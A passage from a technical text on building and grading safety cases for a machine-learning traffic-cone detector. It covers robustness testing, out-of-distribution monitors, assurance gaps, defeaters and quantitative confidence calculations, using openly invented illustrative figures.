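A safety engineer also wants to know whether a correct result is stable. In a robustness check, the team takes an image in which the detector finds the cone, changes it slightly, typically by adding random noise, blurring it or changing its brightness, and runs the detector again. The team can also search for the smallest change that makes the network fail. Any such change gives the team an example to study, but a harmful change may exist even if the search does not find one.

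Dong and colleagues think it is usually more useful to know what proportion of changes are harmful than whether any harmful change exists, since every practical application accepts some risk. The failure-free bound applies here too. If 300 random disturbances of one image cause no failure, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of disturbances of that kind would cause one. However, the team chooses the kind of disturbance, and it may test for electronic noise when the real problem is raindrops on the lens.

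The team also has to check that stable results are correct, because a detector that misses a faint cone before and after every disturbance would still look stable. Dong and colleagues combine stability and correctness in the probability that a random input is misclassified. They weight the results for small regions of inputs by how often each region occurs in use. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, where conditions are easier to describe than on a motorway.

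Formal verification can settle the question completely for one small region. Paterson and colleagues note that a single high-definition frame contains over 6 million values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are more than 3^6,000,000 possible images, far too many to test individually. If it finishes in time, a verification tool either proves that the network still finds the cone in all of them or gives a counterexample.

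Researchers compare these tools at a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers defined standard formats for networks and properties and ran the tools on hardware of equal cost. This makes the tools easier to compare and easier for a developer to replace. The competition does not by itself show that any of them could verify a network as large as the cone detector.

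Burton and Herd consider formal verification limited to a small part of the input space or to a simplified version of it. A proof about one photograph covers very little of what happens on a road. When the sun comes out, most pixels change by far more than one step, so the new image is outside the region. The developer can repeat the proof for a thousand photographs, but then has to justify the choice of photographs, which brings back the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4. Formal verification is much better suited to a component with a few well-understood inputs, because the regions can then cover most of what the component will receive.

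### Testing a monitor for unfamiliar inputs

A developer may try to compensate for these gaps with a monitor that rejects out-of-distribution inputs, but the monitor also needs evidence. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), researchers usually test out-of-distribution detection by treating one dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar. "Near" unfamiliar sets contain similar pictures of classes that the network has not learned. "Far" sets differ greatly, such as handwritten digits when the familiar set contains small photographs.

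Researchers commonly report two scores. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. The other score is the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept a fixed share of familiar ones, typically 95%.

A monitor can get a good score of either kind and still raise too many false alarms for use in a car. At 20 frames per second, rejecting 5% of familiar frames means about one false alarm every second. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and that the monitor rejects 90% of those. Among 100,000 frames, it would correctly reject 90 and wrongly reject 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be justified. The developer therefore has to test the monitor at the threshold it will use in the car, with unfamiliar inputs as frequent as they are expected to be there.

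Recent work has also found faults in the tests themselves. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examined the current benchmark for object detectors, which assumes that the unfamiliar images contain no familiar objects, but some contain people, whom the detector has learned to recognise. In one part of the benchmark, the detector made no prediction above its threshold in up to 59% of the images, so a monitor that judges its predictions would have nothing to judge. This matters for cones, because a detector that ignores a flat plate on the road draws no box, and such a monitor would give no warning when one is needed. The paper proposes using labels of the unknown objects to count those that the detector ignores.

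*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trained detectors to find unfamiliar objects directly, using street scenes to which software had added such objects. Their performance varied across three benchmarks, one of which uses pictures from the web instead of a vehicle's camera. The paper also tested VOS, an existing method, which found very few unfamiliar objects. A plain detector trained only on familiar objects did better than VOS on every benchmark when the researchers counted all its detections as unfamiliar, though it raised five times as many false alarms on the web pictures. A developer should therefore compare any monitor with a simple alternative before citing it in a safety case.

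Artificial examples can also mislead because, as Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) point out in *phepy*, synthetic unfamiliar inputs can conflict with real familiar ones and blur the boundary between them. Because testing on real data is complicated, they use three toy problems simple enough to plot, so that anyone can see which inputs the monitor should reject. These problems can expose basic flaws in a monitor, but they don't show whether it can recognise a strange object on a motorway.

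These problems appear in Burton and Herd's table for the pedestrian network, which has two rows on asserted solutions.

| Claim | Problem with the evidence | Uncertainty | Proposed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2.1: The team has defined the possible inputs well enough | Nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian, so the definition is only qualitative | Potentially severe, possibly ignorance (level 4) | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment and collect observations in operation |
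| G4.3: Other parts of the design limit the effects of remaining errors | It is hard to determine how well out-of-distribution detection works | Levels 3 and 4, because unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define | Dedicated tests, including synthetic and altered images |

For G4.3, an experiment can give a precise success rate for the inputs that the team chose, but justifying that choice is hard. The team also has to distinguish failures caused by unfamiliar inputs from failures with other causes. Otherwise, it may credit the monitor with preventing errors unrelated to unfamiliarity.

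The proposed tests with synthetic images address rarity but leave the definition open. A team could paste flat plates into 300 images of roadworks and find that the monitor rejects 270. That would be good evidence about flat plates pasted in this way, but weak evidence about any other marker. The team would learn more by pasting in several kinds of object, keeping some of them out of the monitor's training, and reporting the result for each kind.

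## Supporting the inference

At ACP-I, the developer of the cone detector asserts that G2 to G6, if true, are enough to establish G1. A reviewer can test this assertion by assuming every sub-claim is true and looking for realistic circumstances in which G1 would still be false. If such circumstances exist, more evidence for the same sub-claims will not fix the inference.

An argument from test results to the conclusion that a vehicle is safe can fail in three places. The measured properties may not be enough to show that the detector meets its safety requirement. The test inputs may differ from those the detector receives in operation. And the vehicle may be unsafe even if the detector meets its requirement.

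### From measured properties to the requirement

A team often can't measure directly whether the contract's guarantees *G* hold. As Burton and Herd describe it, the team instead measures a set of properties *P*, such as recall and robustness, and relies on the hypothesis that a model with these properties will also meet *G*.

Recall, for example, depends on a rule for deciding when a predicted box matches a real cone. Under a common rule, the two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. A box of the right size can then be too high by a third of its height and still count as a find. For a cone 75 cm tall, that is 25 cm. Suppose the planner works out the distance from the bottom edge of the box, and the camera is 1.3 m above a flat road. A cone 50 m away then appears to be at a distance of

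50 × 1.3 / (1.3 − 0.25) ≈ 62 m

The detector has violated its guarantee to put a box around the cone, and the planner is using a distance that is 12 m too long. This error does not lower recall, and a robustness check would not reveal it if the box stays in the same wrong place after each disturbance.

Burton and Herd also want the team to test the safety requirements directly, partly to confirm that a component with the chosen properties meets them. The cone team could drive along a row of real cones on a closed track and compare the distances the planner uses with surveyed distances. If the detector has met all its targets for *P* and the distances are still wrong, the list of properties is incomplete.

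### From the test set to the road

To write the acceptance condition as a sum, let *f(i)* be 1 if the output for input *i* violates the guarantees and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w(i)* be the probability of meeting input *i* in operation, among all inputs that satisfy the assumptions *A*. The actual failure rate is then

λ = Σ *w(i)* *f(i)*

and the component is acceptably safe if 1 − λ ≥ AC. Nobody knows *w(i)* for motorway traffic, so the team estimates the failure rate from *n* test inputs *j*:

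λₘ = (1/*n*) Σ *f(j)*

This estimate gives every test input the same weight, 1/*n*. The assurance gap is the difference between λ and λₘ. The team often counts violations of *P* instead of *G*, so any mismatch between the properties and the requirement adds to the gap.

Suppose that the developer has extended the operating domain to include night and that the detector misses 3% of cones by day and 15% at night.

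| | Share of cones at night | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2% |
| Operation | 40% | 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.8% |

The test result is correct. If the test set contained 10,000 independent cones, the 95% interval would be about 3.8% to 4.6%, well below the contract's limit of 5%. The inference from the test to the road still fails, because the detector exceeds the limit when more than one cone in six appears at night.

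The wording of G3 determines where the mistake lies in the diagram. If G3 means only that the images include every relevant condition, it is true here, and the mistake is in the inference to G1. If it means that the conditions appear in the same proportions as on the road, G3 is false. This second, stronger wording makes the inference easier to defend but G3 much harder to support.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends choosing test inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the target domain. This is hard to combine with the AMLAS advice to over-represent troublesome cases. A team can do both if it reports each condition separately and weights the results by how often each condition occurs, as in the bottom row of the table. The team also needs a separate source for the weights, such as records of when road crews work.

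Weighting corrects only for recorded conditions. If the night images all show dry roads, the 15% miss rate is an estimate for the wrong mix of nights. Burton and Herd relate the acceptance condition to what Frank Knight in 1921 called a decision under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A developer who knows the two miss rates but not the share of night driving is deciding under what Knight called uncertainty. This developer can safely promise only the worse miss rate, 15%.

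### From the detector to the vehicle

*Safe AI* (2022) describes the link between component and system as a conditional probability, the probability that the system is unsafe given that its perception unit violates its specification. A low value means that the rest of the vehicle copes well with the detector's failures. But the vehicle can also be unsafe when the detector does everything in its contract, so the full calculation has two terms:

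P(unsafe) = P(violation) × P(unsafe | violation) + P(no violation) × P(unsafe | no violation)

Suppose that the detector violates its contract at 2% of construction sites and that the car is unsafe at 5% of those. Suppose also that the car is unsafe at 0.1% of the other sites, perhaps because a cone was three-quarters hidden and therefore outside the contract, or because the planner misread a complete row. The total is

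0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002

or about 1 site in 500. Roughly half of this risk comes from sites where the detector kept to its contract, so even a perfect detector would only halve it. The figures are invented, but a developer who has no estimate for the second term can't say how much the detector's safety case contributes to the safety of the car.

Dong and colleagues break down a safety target for the whole system into requirements on its learned components. They combine a hazard and operability study, a systematic way of identifying hazards, with fault trees that contain probabilities. To check that the target is acceptable, they propose comparing it with human performance or with systems that don't use machine learning. They call this the most practical solution for now and do not think any generic answer exists yet.

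A fault tree makes the inference explicit enough to criticise. If the tree has a branch for a missed cone but none for a cone detected at the wrong distance, the team will derive a limit on missed cones but not on distance errors.

### Finding out why the component fails

Burton and Herd's table for the pedestrian network has two rows on asserted inferences.

| Claim | Problem with the inference | Uncertainty | Proposed improvement |
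|---|---|---|---|
| G2.2: The requirements on the model are complete and consistent with those on the component | The chosen properties may not reflect the weaknesses that can violate the safety requirements | Level 3, because the set of properties may be incomplete or invalid | Systematic safety analysis based on measured performance |
| G4.3: Other parts of the design limit the effects of remaining errors | It is uncertain whether unfamiliar inputs matter and how much they add to the overall failure rate | Severe, because the team has too little insight into the true causes of failure | Systematic safety analysis, with experiments on whether unfamiliar inputs cause errors and how often they occur |

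Both improvements require the team to study causes. The team can work backwards from a violated requirement or forwards from a weakness in the model. For the cone detector, it could start with the 106 missed cones in the test report. Suppose it finds that 48 were partly hidden, 25 were only a few pixels high, 15 had dirt over their white bands, and 18 had nothing obvious in common.

These groups do not yet establish what causes the misses. Dirty cones tend to stand where lorries leave the site, and the air there is often full of dust, which might be causing the misses instead. A targeted experiment can separate the two explanations. The team rebuilds the 15 scenes in a simulator, checks that the detector misses the cones there too, and then cleans the cones but leaves the dust in the air. In a second run, it removes the dust and leaves the cones dirty. If the detector finds 13 of the clean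 cones in dusty air but only 2 of the dirty cones in clear air, the dirt on the bands is the main cause. The team can then add recall for dirty cones to its list of properties, with its own limit.

The 18 unexplained misses are the more serious problem for ACP-I, because the strategy under G1 is to argue over the causes of failure, and nobody knows what caused these. Gathering more images of dirty cones would not address them.

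For G4.3, the team has to find out how many failures a monitor for unfamiliar inputs could prevent at all. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that the detector fails in half of those, and that it fails in 4% of frames overall. Unfamiliar inputs then account for failures in

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or 0.05% of frames. That is one failure in 80. The developer could have excellent evidence that the monitor works and still have little reason to conclude that it makes the detector much safer. The true benefit may be even smaller, because some of the unfamiliar frames may also be dark or blurred, and the detector might have failed in them anyway. The monitor could still be worthwhile if the failures it prevents are unusually dangerous, but then the developer has to argue for it on those grounds.

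When the task is too complex for analysis to justify the choice of properties, Burton and Herd propose simplifying the task or environment and gathering more observations from operation, as they do for G2.1.

### Lines of argument that share a weakness

A developer can also support a conclusion in several independent ways, so that it still has support if one of the inferences is bad. But these ways may only appear independent. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) advises reviewers to check for dependency, and gives the example of two forms of evidence that both start from the same flawed model of the system.

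In machine learning, the shared flaw is often in the data. Suppose the instructions for labellers mention only upright cones, although the contract also covers cones lying on the road. The detector learns to ignore fallen cones and the held-out test does not count them as misses, as with the faint cones in front of the dark barrier. The robustness check starts from cones that the detector has found, so it never includes a fallen one. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs was trained on the same images, which contain many fallen cones, so it does not flag them. The developer therefore has three favourable results, none of which shows whether the detector can find fallen cones.

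One way to find such overlaps is to list what each line of argument depends on. This list is invented.

| Line of argument | Road images | Labelling instructions | Team's list of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated drives | No | No | Yes |
| Track test with real cones | No | No | Yes |

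Simulated drives and track tests do not depend on the labels, so they could reveal the problem. But their planners choose scenes from the team's list of conditions. If that list also omits fallen cones, neither the simulator nor the track will include any, and none of the five lines of evidence will reveal this weakness.

The developer can address this by getting at least one line of evidence from people who did not use the shared material. For example, without showing a road crew the list, the developer could ask them to set up a site on the track and disturb it in the ways that traffic and wind usually do. Even a small test like this may support the safety case more than another thousand images from the old source.

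Hawkins and colleagues want the overall confidence argument to cover shared deficits and to explain how strong evidence in one place makes up for a deficit elsewhere. The developer should check that explanation for shared weaknesses too. The monitor can't make up for what the detector failed to learn about fallen cones if both were trained on the same images.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the argument

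People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins discusses the criticism, made most prominently by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Authors start by presuming the system is safe, look for supporting evidence, and tend to ignore evidence against it. The bias is likely to be worse if they write the case after the design is finished, when acting on a serious objection would be expensive.

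Hawkins therefore makes the search for objections part of writing the safety case. After breaking a claim into sub-claims, the case's writer looks for *defeaters*, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or an inference. The writer deals with the significant ones before going on to the next level. At suitable points, people who did not help develop the case review it.

Defeaters work in two ways. A *rebuttal* is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as recordings in which the detector misses far more cones than the contract allows. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the support for a claim is inadequate, whether or not the claim is true. SCSC gives the example of inferring that a driver is breaking the speed limit because they are travelling at 80 mph. The inference fails if the road is private. The difference in the share of night driving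 between the test set and the road is also an undercutting defeater, because it removes a reason for trusting the 4.2% without showing how the detector performs. The standard acknowledges that it uses the two terms inconsistently, so a project should define them.

GSN represents a defeater as a goal or a solution, with a dashed arrow to the element or arrow it challenges. If the defeater is a claim, it needs support like any other claim. A cross over an element or arrow marks it as defeated. Sub-goals support their parent jointly, so a reviewer who doubts that they suffice has to challenge the strategy between them and the parent. If there is no strategy, the safety case's author adds one.

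A defeater can be wrong, and the author can answer it with another defeater. If the answer succeeds, the cross moves from the target to the original defeater, and the target is valid again. Project teams can choose how to treat the target in the meantime. In SCSC's worked example, it counts as defeated until someone answers the challenge. The standard also lets teams treat the challenge as only a recorded doubt that they still have to resolve. The stricter rule protects better against confirmation bias, but it lets a careless objection block a sound claim.

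If nobody can answer a defeater, experts have to decide how much of the argument it undermines. SCSC describes a claim that rests on an argument about the product, an argument about the process and evidence from the field. If the field evidence fails, the claim may still hold with weaker support. An author who wants approval has an interest in reaching that conclusion, so it makes sense to follow SCSC's suggestion and write down the grounds for it. The project may also accept the doubt and leave the defeater in the finished diagram.

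### What an author can do about a defeater

Hawkins lists five responses to a defeater: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or require monitoring. He tries them out on a simplified infusion pump, whose hazard log at first contains only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

| Defeater | Response |
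|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about the engineers, the reviews and the control of documents |
| A user may modify the pump | A rebuttal, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Patients may not use the pump as the guide describes | An operational argument about instructions, training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team identified hazards, and a procedure for reporting new ones |
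| Experience with earlier pumps shows a risk of allergic reactions, which is missing from the log | A new entry in the log and a new claim in the safety argument |

Some of the support does not exist at approval. Nobody can produce audit reports until patients are using the pump, so the operational argument is partly a plan at first.

The response to the allergy risk seems incomplete. Adding the hazard corrects the log, but the omission is also evidence against the process that produced the log. The confidence argument relies on that process being rigorous, carried out by qualified people and thoroughly reviewed, yet it missed a hazard already known from similar pumps. The author should find out why before citing the process as a reason to think the revised log is complete. The same applies when a machine learning team finds that its test data lacks a condition and simply adds images of it.

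Hawkins recommends keeping a record of defeaters even after the author has answered them, preferably in a separate view that readers can switch on. A later reviewer can then see which doubts the team considered and why it chose this argument. Without the record, someone might remove a safeguard because its purpose is no longer clear.

The method is plausible, but Hawkins demonstrates it only on this simple example and leaves validation on complete cases to future work. It also relies on the people most exposed to confirmation bias to look for objections to their own argument. They know the system best and may find faults an outsider would miss. But they are unlikely to question assumptions the whole team shares, so those assumptions still need independent review.

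In an inductive argument, one can in theory always think of another fact that would undermine an inference, so the search for such facts has to stop somewhere. SCSC advises using judgement, and Hawkins limits the search to significant challenges. Using SCSC's review criteria, reviewers can ask whether the sub-claims cover the whole conclusion, whether the evidence bears on it directly, whether the evidence concerns the current version, and whether a small change in the evidence would overturn the result. The cone detector's result is fragile in this last respect, because 17 more misses would put it over the limit.

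### Defeaters against the cone detector's argument

This table applies the approach to ACP-I, using the invented findings from above.

| Defeater | What it casts doubt on | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of cones appear at night, but only 10% of those in the test set do | The step from the test result to the road | Keep the function to daylight until the night-time miss rate is much lower |
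| A box that is 25 cm too high still counts as a find | The step from recall to the guarantee | Add a limit on errors in the bottom edge of the box, and check distances on a track |
| Labellers, simulator and track test all left out fallen cones | The independence of the lines of argument | Commission a test from people who have not seen the team's list of conditions |
| 18 of the 106 misses have no known cause | The strategy of arguing over the causes of failure | Accept the doubt for now, with reasons, and keep investigating |

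Accepting a defeater requires an argument too. For the 18 misses, the author can't argue that counter-evidence is unlikely, because the misses are counter-evidence. The author would have to show that the car stays out of the closed lane even when the detector misses such cones, for example by replaying those 18 scenes through the tracker and planner.

If the 18 missed cones are scattered over many sites, the neighbouring cones probably still mark the edge of the lane, and the team may reasonably accept the doubt. If a dozen of them stood in one row, the detector may have missed a whole lane closure for a reason nobody understands. The developer should then restrict the function or add another safeguard before claiming G1, even though the overall miss rate is the same in both cases.

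## Grading and calculating confidence in the whole argument

After the developer of the cone detector has answered or accepted every defeater, someone still has to decide whether the safety case as a whole is good enough. That decision depends on how the case's strongly and weakly supported assertions combine. Rushby considers this a fundamental difficulty because there is no generally agreed way to assess an argument whose steps fall short of proof.

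### A verdict or a number

Reviewers can discuss the argument and reach a verdict in words. They might find that ACP-S has good support and that ACP-I is weak because nobody knows why the detector missed 18 of the cones. They can add grades such as Burton and Herd's levels of uncertainty. The decision-maker then knows what to repair or restrict, but will find it hard to judge whether another month of testing would be worth its cost.

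A calculated confidence makes such comparisons easier. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, want to use it to compare arguments, to see how confidence is spread across an argument, and to decide how much less evidence a less dangerous component needs. They also show how it can enter an estimate of risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀

Here P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₀ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the car enters a closed lane at 1 site in 10,000 if the argument is correct and at 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the risk is about 1 in 1,700. More than 80% of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so a better detector would help much less than a better reason to believe the argument.

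Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of how verbal and numerical statements of confidence can each mislead. People interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Engineers had serious qualitative concerns about seals in cold weather before the Challenger disaster, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns.

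### Opinions in subjective logic

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues calculate confidence with subjective logic, which keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An *opinion* about a statement consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate *a*, the probability one would assign without any evidence, which is often 0.5. The opinion's expected value, *b* + *a* × *u*, expresses it as a single probability.

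If there are *r* observations in favour of the statement and *s* against it, the opinion is

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The prior weight *W* sets how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. It is usually 2, which with a base rate of 0.5 is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The opinion then corresponds to the Beta distribution obtained by updating a uniform prior on the evidence. The table compares the cone detector's test with an invented test of only 23 cones.

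| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 22 cones found, 1 missed | 0.880 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| 2,334 cones found, 106 missed | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.956 |

Recall is just under 96% in both tests, but the small one leaves a hundred times as much uncertainty.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add some uncertainty by hand to allow for their doubts about the dataset. If the team moved a tenth of the belief and disbelief to uncertainty, the opinion would become (0.860, 0.039, 0.101). By the formula for *u*, a test with only about 18 cones would give the same uncertainty, so the correction would cancel almost all the reduction in uncertainty from the other 2,422 cones. The team would therefore need a reason for choosing a tenth rather than a hundredth.

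### A hit rate is not confidence in a claim

An opinion should express how strongly we believe a claim. The safety case needs the claim that true recall is at least 95%, which allows up to 5 misses in every 100 cones. But the formulas count every miss as evidence against the claim and every hit as evidence for it. The resulting belief of 0.956 is close to the detector's hit rate and would be the same for any required recall, including 90%, which the detector almost certainly meets, and 97%, which it almost certainly doesn't.

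More testing doesn't solve this. If the team tested a hundred times as many cones and measured the same recall, it could be practically sure that true recall is above 95%, but belief would still be about 0.957. The opinion fits a different statement, that the detector will find the next cone from the same source.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues do not answer this objection. They add uncertainty to account for a different problem, that the test data may not be good enough.

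Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a probability that is part of a claim, such as a limit on how often a system fails on demand, and a probability that measures someone's confidence that a claim is true. Dong and colleagues use the first kind when they argue about the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. For the cone detector, the 95% recall threshold is part of the claim. The confidence to carry up the argument is the probability that true recall meets that threshold, which was 0.93 if the cones are independent.

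If the team instead carries the hit rate up through the argument, the result is hard to interpret. For example, multiplying the hit rate of 0.956 by a 0.95 degree of belief that the labels are accurate gives 0.91, which is neither a share of cones nor the probability that the detector meets its requirement.

### Calculating through the diagram

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend subjective logic from single claims to a complete GSN argument. Goals, evidence and assumptions have opinions, and each link has a pair of conditional opinions. One states what to think of the claim if its premise is true, and the other states what to think of it if the premise is false. Conditional deduction combines the pair with the opinion on the premise. In ordinary probabilities, this would be

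P(claim) = P(premise) × P(claim | premise) + P(no premise) × P(claim | no premise)

The pair is the numerical counterpart of the defence at an assurance claim point. For example, the confidence argument behind ACP-I would have to justify an opinion on G1 given that G2 to G6 are all true.

When a claim has several supports, the calculation first combines them in a way that depends on the purpose of the strategy.

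| Purpose of the strategy | Operator | Rule for two supports | Example for the cone detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a claim into parts that must all hold | Conjunction | Disbelief is 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) | G2 to G6 under G1 |
| Offer alternatives, each of which is enough | Disjunction | Belief is 1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂) | Either the detector or the map makes the car slow down |
| Strengthen one claim with several sources | Fusion | For independent sources, add up the successes and failures | A test on images and a test on a track |

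Herd and colleagues try this on a small argument with three items of evidence. Its top claim needs two subclaims. The first is that a hazard has been mitigated, which is supported by a tested claim and by one that has no evidence yet. The second holds if either of two protective measures works. For every support link, they assign the conclusion a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if the premise is true, and a disbelief of 1 if the premise is false.

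| Claim | Belief with fully believed evidence | Belief with mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested claim about the hazard | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The hazard has been mitigated | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| First protective measure works | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Second protective measure works | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| At least one measure is enough | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Top claim | 0.86 | 0.74 |

In the mixed case, belief in the three items of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the top claim ends up with disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21.

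Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because every link reduces it. An author who inserts an intermediate claim to make the diagram easier to read adds another link and lowers the result, although the system and the evidence have not changed. The author could set belief across the new link to 1 if the step is trivial, but then has to decide which steps are trivial.

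The claim without evidence costs nothing in this example. Its opinion is (0, 0, 1), and fusing that with the tested claim is like adding zero successes and zero failures. This is reasonable if the missing evidence would only have been a bonus. If the argument needs both claims, the strategy is a conjunction. With base rates of 0.5, belief in a conjunction is

*b*₁*b*₂ + (*b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂) / 3

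With belief in the tested claim at 0.95 and no evidence for the other claim, this gives about 0.32. The same missing evidence therefore leaves belief at 0.95 or cuts it to 0.32, depending on how the author classifies the strategy. A reviewer should check that classification before looking at the numbers.

Herd and colleagues describe setting disbelief to 1 when a premise is false as a conservative choice for necessary premises. This makes sense if the premise is that the camera works. But if the premise is that a test report is trustworthy and it turns out not to be, the detector may still be good. The second conditional opinion should then be mostly uncertainty, which subjective logic can distinguish from disbelief but a single probability can't.

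### Keeping the context or averaging it out

A claim with an assumption attached is meant to hold only under that assumption. Herd and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. One is to keep the condition, so that every claim further up also holds only under the assumption. The other is to average the condition out with the same deduction as for a support link, and mark the assumption as used so that nobody discounts for it again higher up.

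Take the claim at ACP-C that the description of the operating domain fits the roadworks where drivers will use the function. Suppose we have 90% confidence in this claim, 85% confidence in G1 if it is true, and 20% if it is false. Averaging gives

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.785

A manufacturer deciding about a whole market might use this figure. A road authority that knows which cones it uses shouldn't, because its confidence is 85% if they match the description and 20% if they don't. Keeping the condition in the claim lets each of them choose which figure to use, but a long argument may then end in a claim with a dozen conditions.

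Herd and colleagues also vary the opinion on the assumption in their example, and confidence in the top claim falls with it. They label their lowest setting, (0, 1, 0), "full uncertainty", but in subjective logic it is total disbelief. For the cone detector, total disbelief would mean knowing that crews use other cones, whereas full uncertainty would mean having no idea what they use. The method only covers context that can be true or false, so there is no opinion to average for a context box that only defines a term.

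### Rival calculations

Other researchers have built confidence calculations on different foundations.

| Method | What assessors provide | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for each variable, given the variables it depends on | Probability that the claim is true | Few teams have data for the tables |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Weight for a claim, against it, and undecided | Belief and plausibility | Many competing rules for combining sources |
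| Baconian count | A list of doubts, with those the team has eliminated | A count such as 3 out of 4 | Trivial and serious doubts count equally |

Dempster–Shafer theory is closely related to subjective logic. The plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its negation, which equals belief plus uncertainty in a subjective logic opinion. A Baconian count of eliminated doubts is easy to explain, but an author can raise it by splitting one eliminated doubt into five.

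Bayesian networks are best suited to complicated dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby model a software test whose result depends on the software and on the *oracle*, the rule for telling a pass from a failure. Both depend on the specification. In their model, incorrect software passes the test 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. If the team first requires a specification that is easy to test against, this falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the input probabilities, but the exercise shows where to look for the weakness. A person has to work out the dependencies, because they do not appear in the safety argument's diagram and a tool cannot derive the network from it.

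For most steps, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer elementary probability, choosing a rule that fits how the subclaims are related. They apply different rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
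| Each builds on the previous one | Multiply conditional confidences (here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Take the average | 0.85 |
| Each addresses the parent claim, with nested coverage | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each addresses the parent claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt in the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3%. Estimating a subclaim at 0.85 rather than 0.80 hardly matters in comparison.

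They also recalculate a published example about a dangerous AI function. The claim that the operator will take it out of service within a week depends on detecting a new kind of cyberattack, updating the safety case and taking the system offline in time. The original estimates for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step builds on the previous one, so multiplying the estimates is correct and gives about 22%. Adding the doubts instead gives a lower limit of 0, which is conservative but useless to a decision maker.

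### Evidence that shares a source

Fusion that assumes independent sources can go badly wrong when the sources overlap. If the team reran the test of 23 cones on the same images, it would get the same result and no new evidence. Fusing the two reports as if they were independent would still give a total of 44 cones found and 2 missed, and would reduce uncertainty from 0.080 to 0.042.

For dependent sources, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging instead, which would leave the opinion in this example unchanged. Many sources are only partly dependent. For example, a test on new images labelled using the same instructions provides some new information, but repeats any mistake in the instructions. Herd and colleagues concede that real arguments often violate the independence assumption, such as when several metrics use the same dataset or model, and leave a systematic treatment to future work.

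Until such a treatment exists, a team can calculate how much dependence could matter. Suppose it has 90% confidence in each of two arguments, either of which would be enough to show that the detector finds fallen cones. If the doubts about them are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both would fail for the same reason, the remaining doubt is 10%. The earlier example, in which the labellers, the simulator and the track test all left out fallen cones, is close to the second case.

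Dependence matters less when every subclaim has to hold. If five subclaims are independent and each has 95% confidence, confidence that all five hold is 77%. With dependence, it could be as low as 75% or as high as 95%. Assuming that G2 to G6 are independent can therefore overstate confidence only slightly, whereas assuming that two alternative safeguards are independent can make the doubt look ten times smaller than it is.

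### Counterexamples

The most thorough criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each published example and then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not lend itself to plausible variations.

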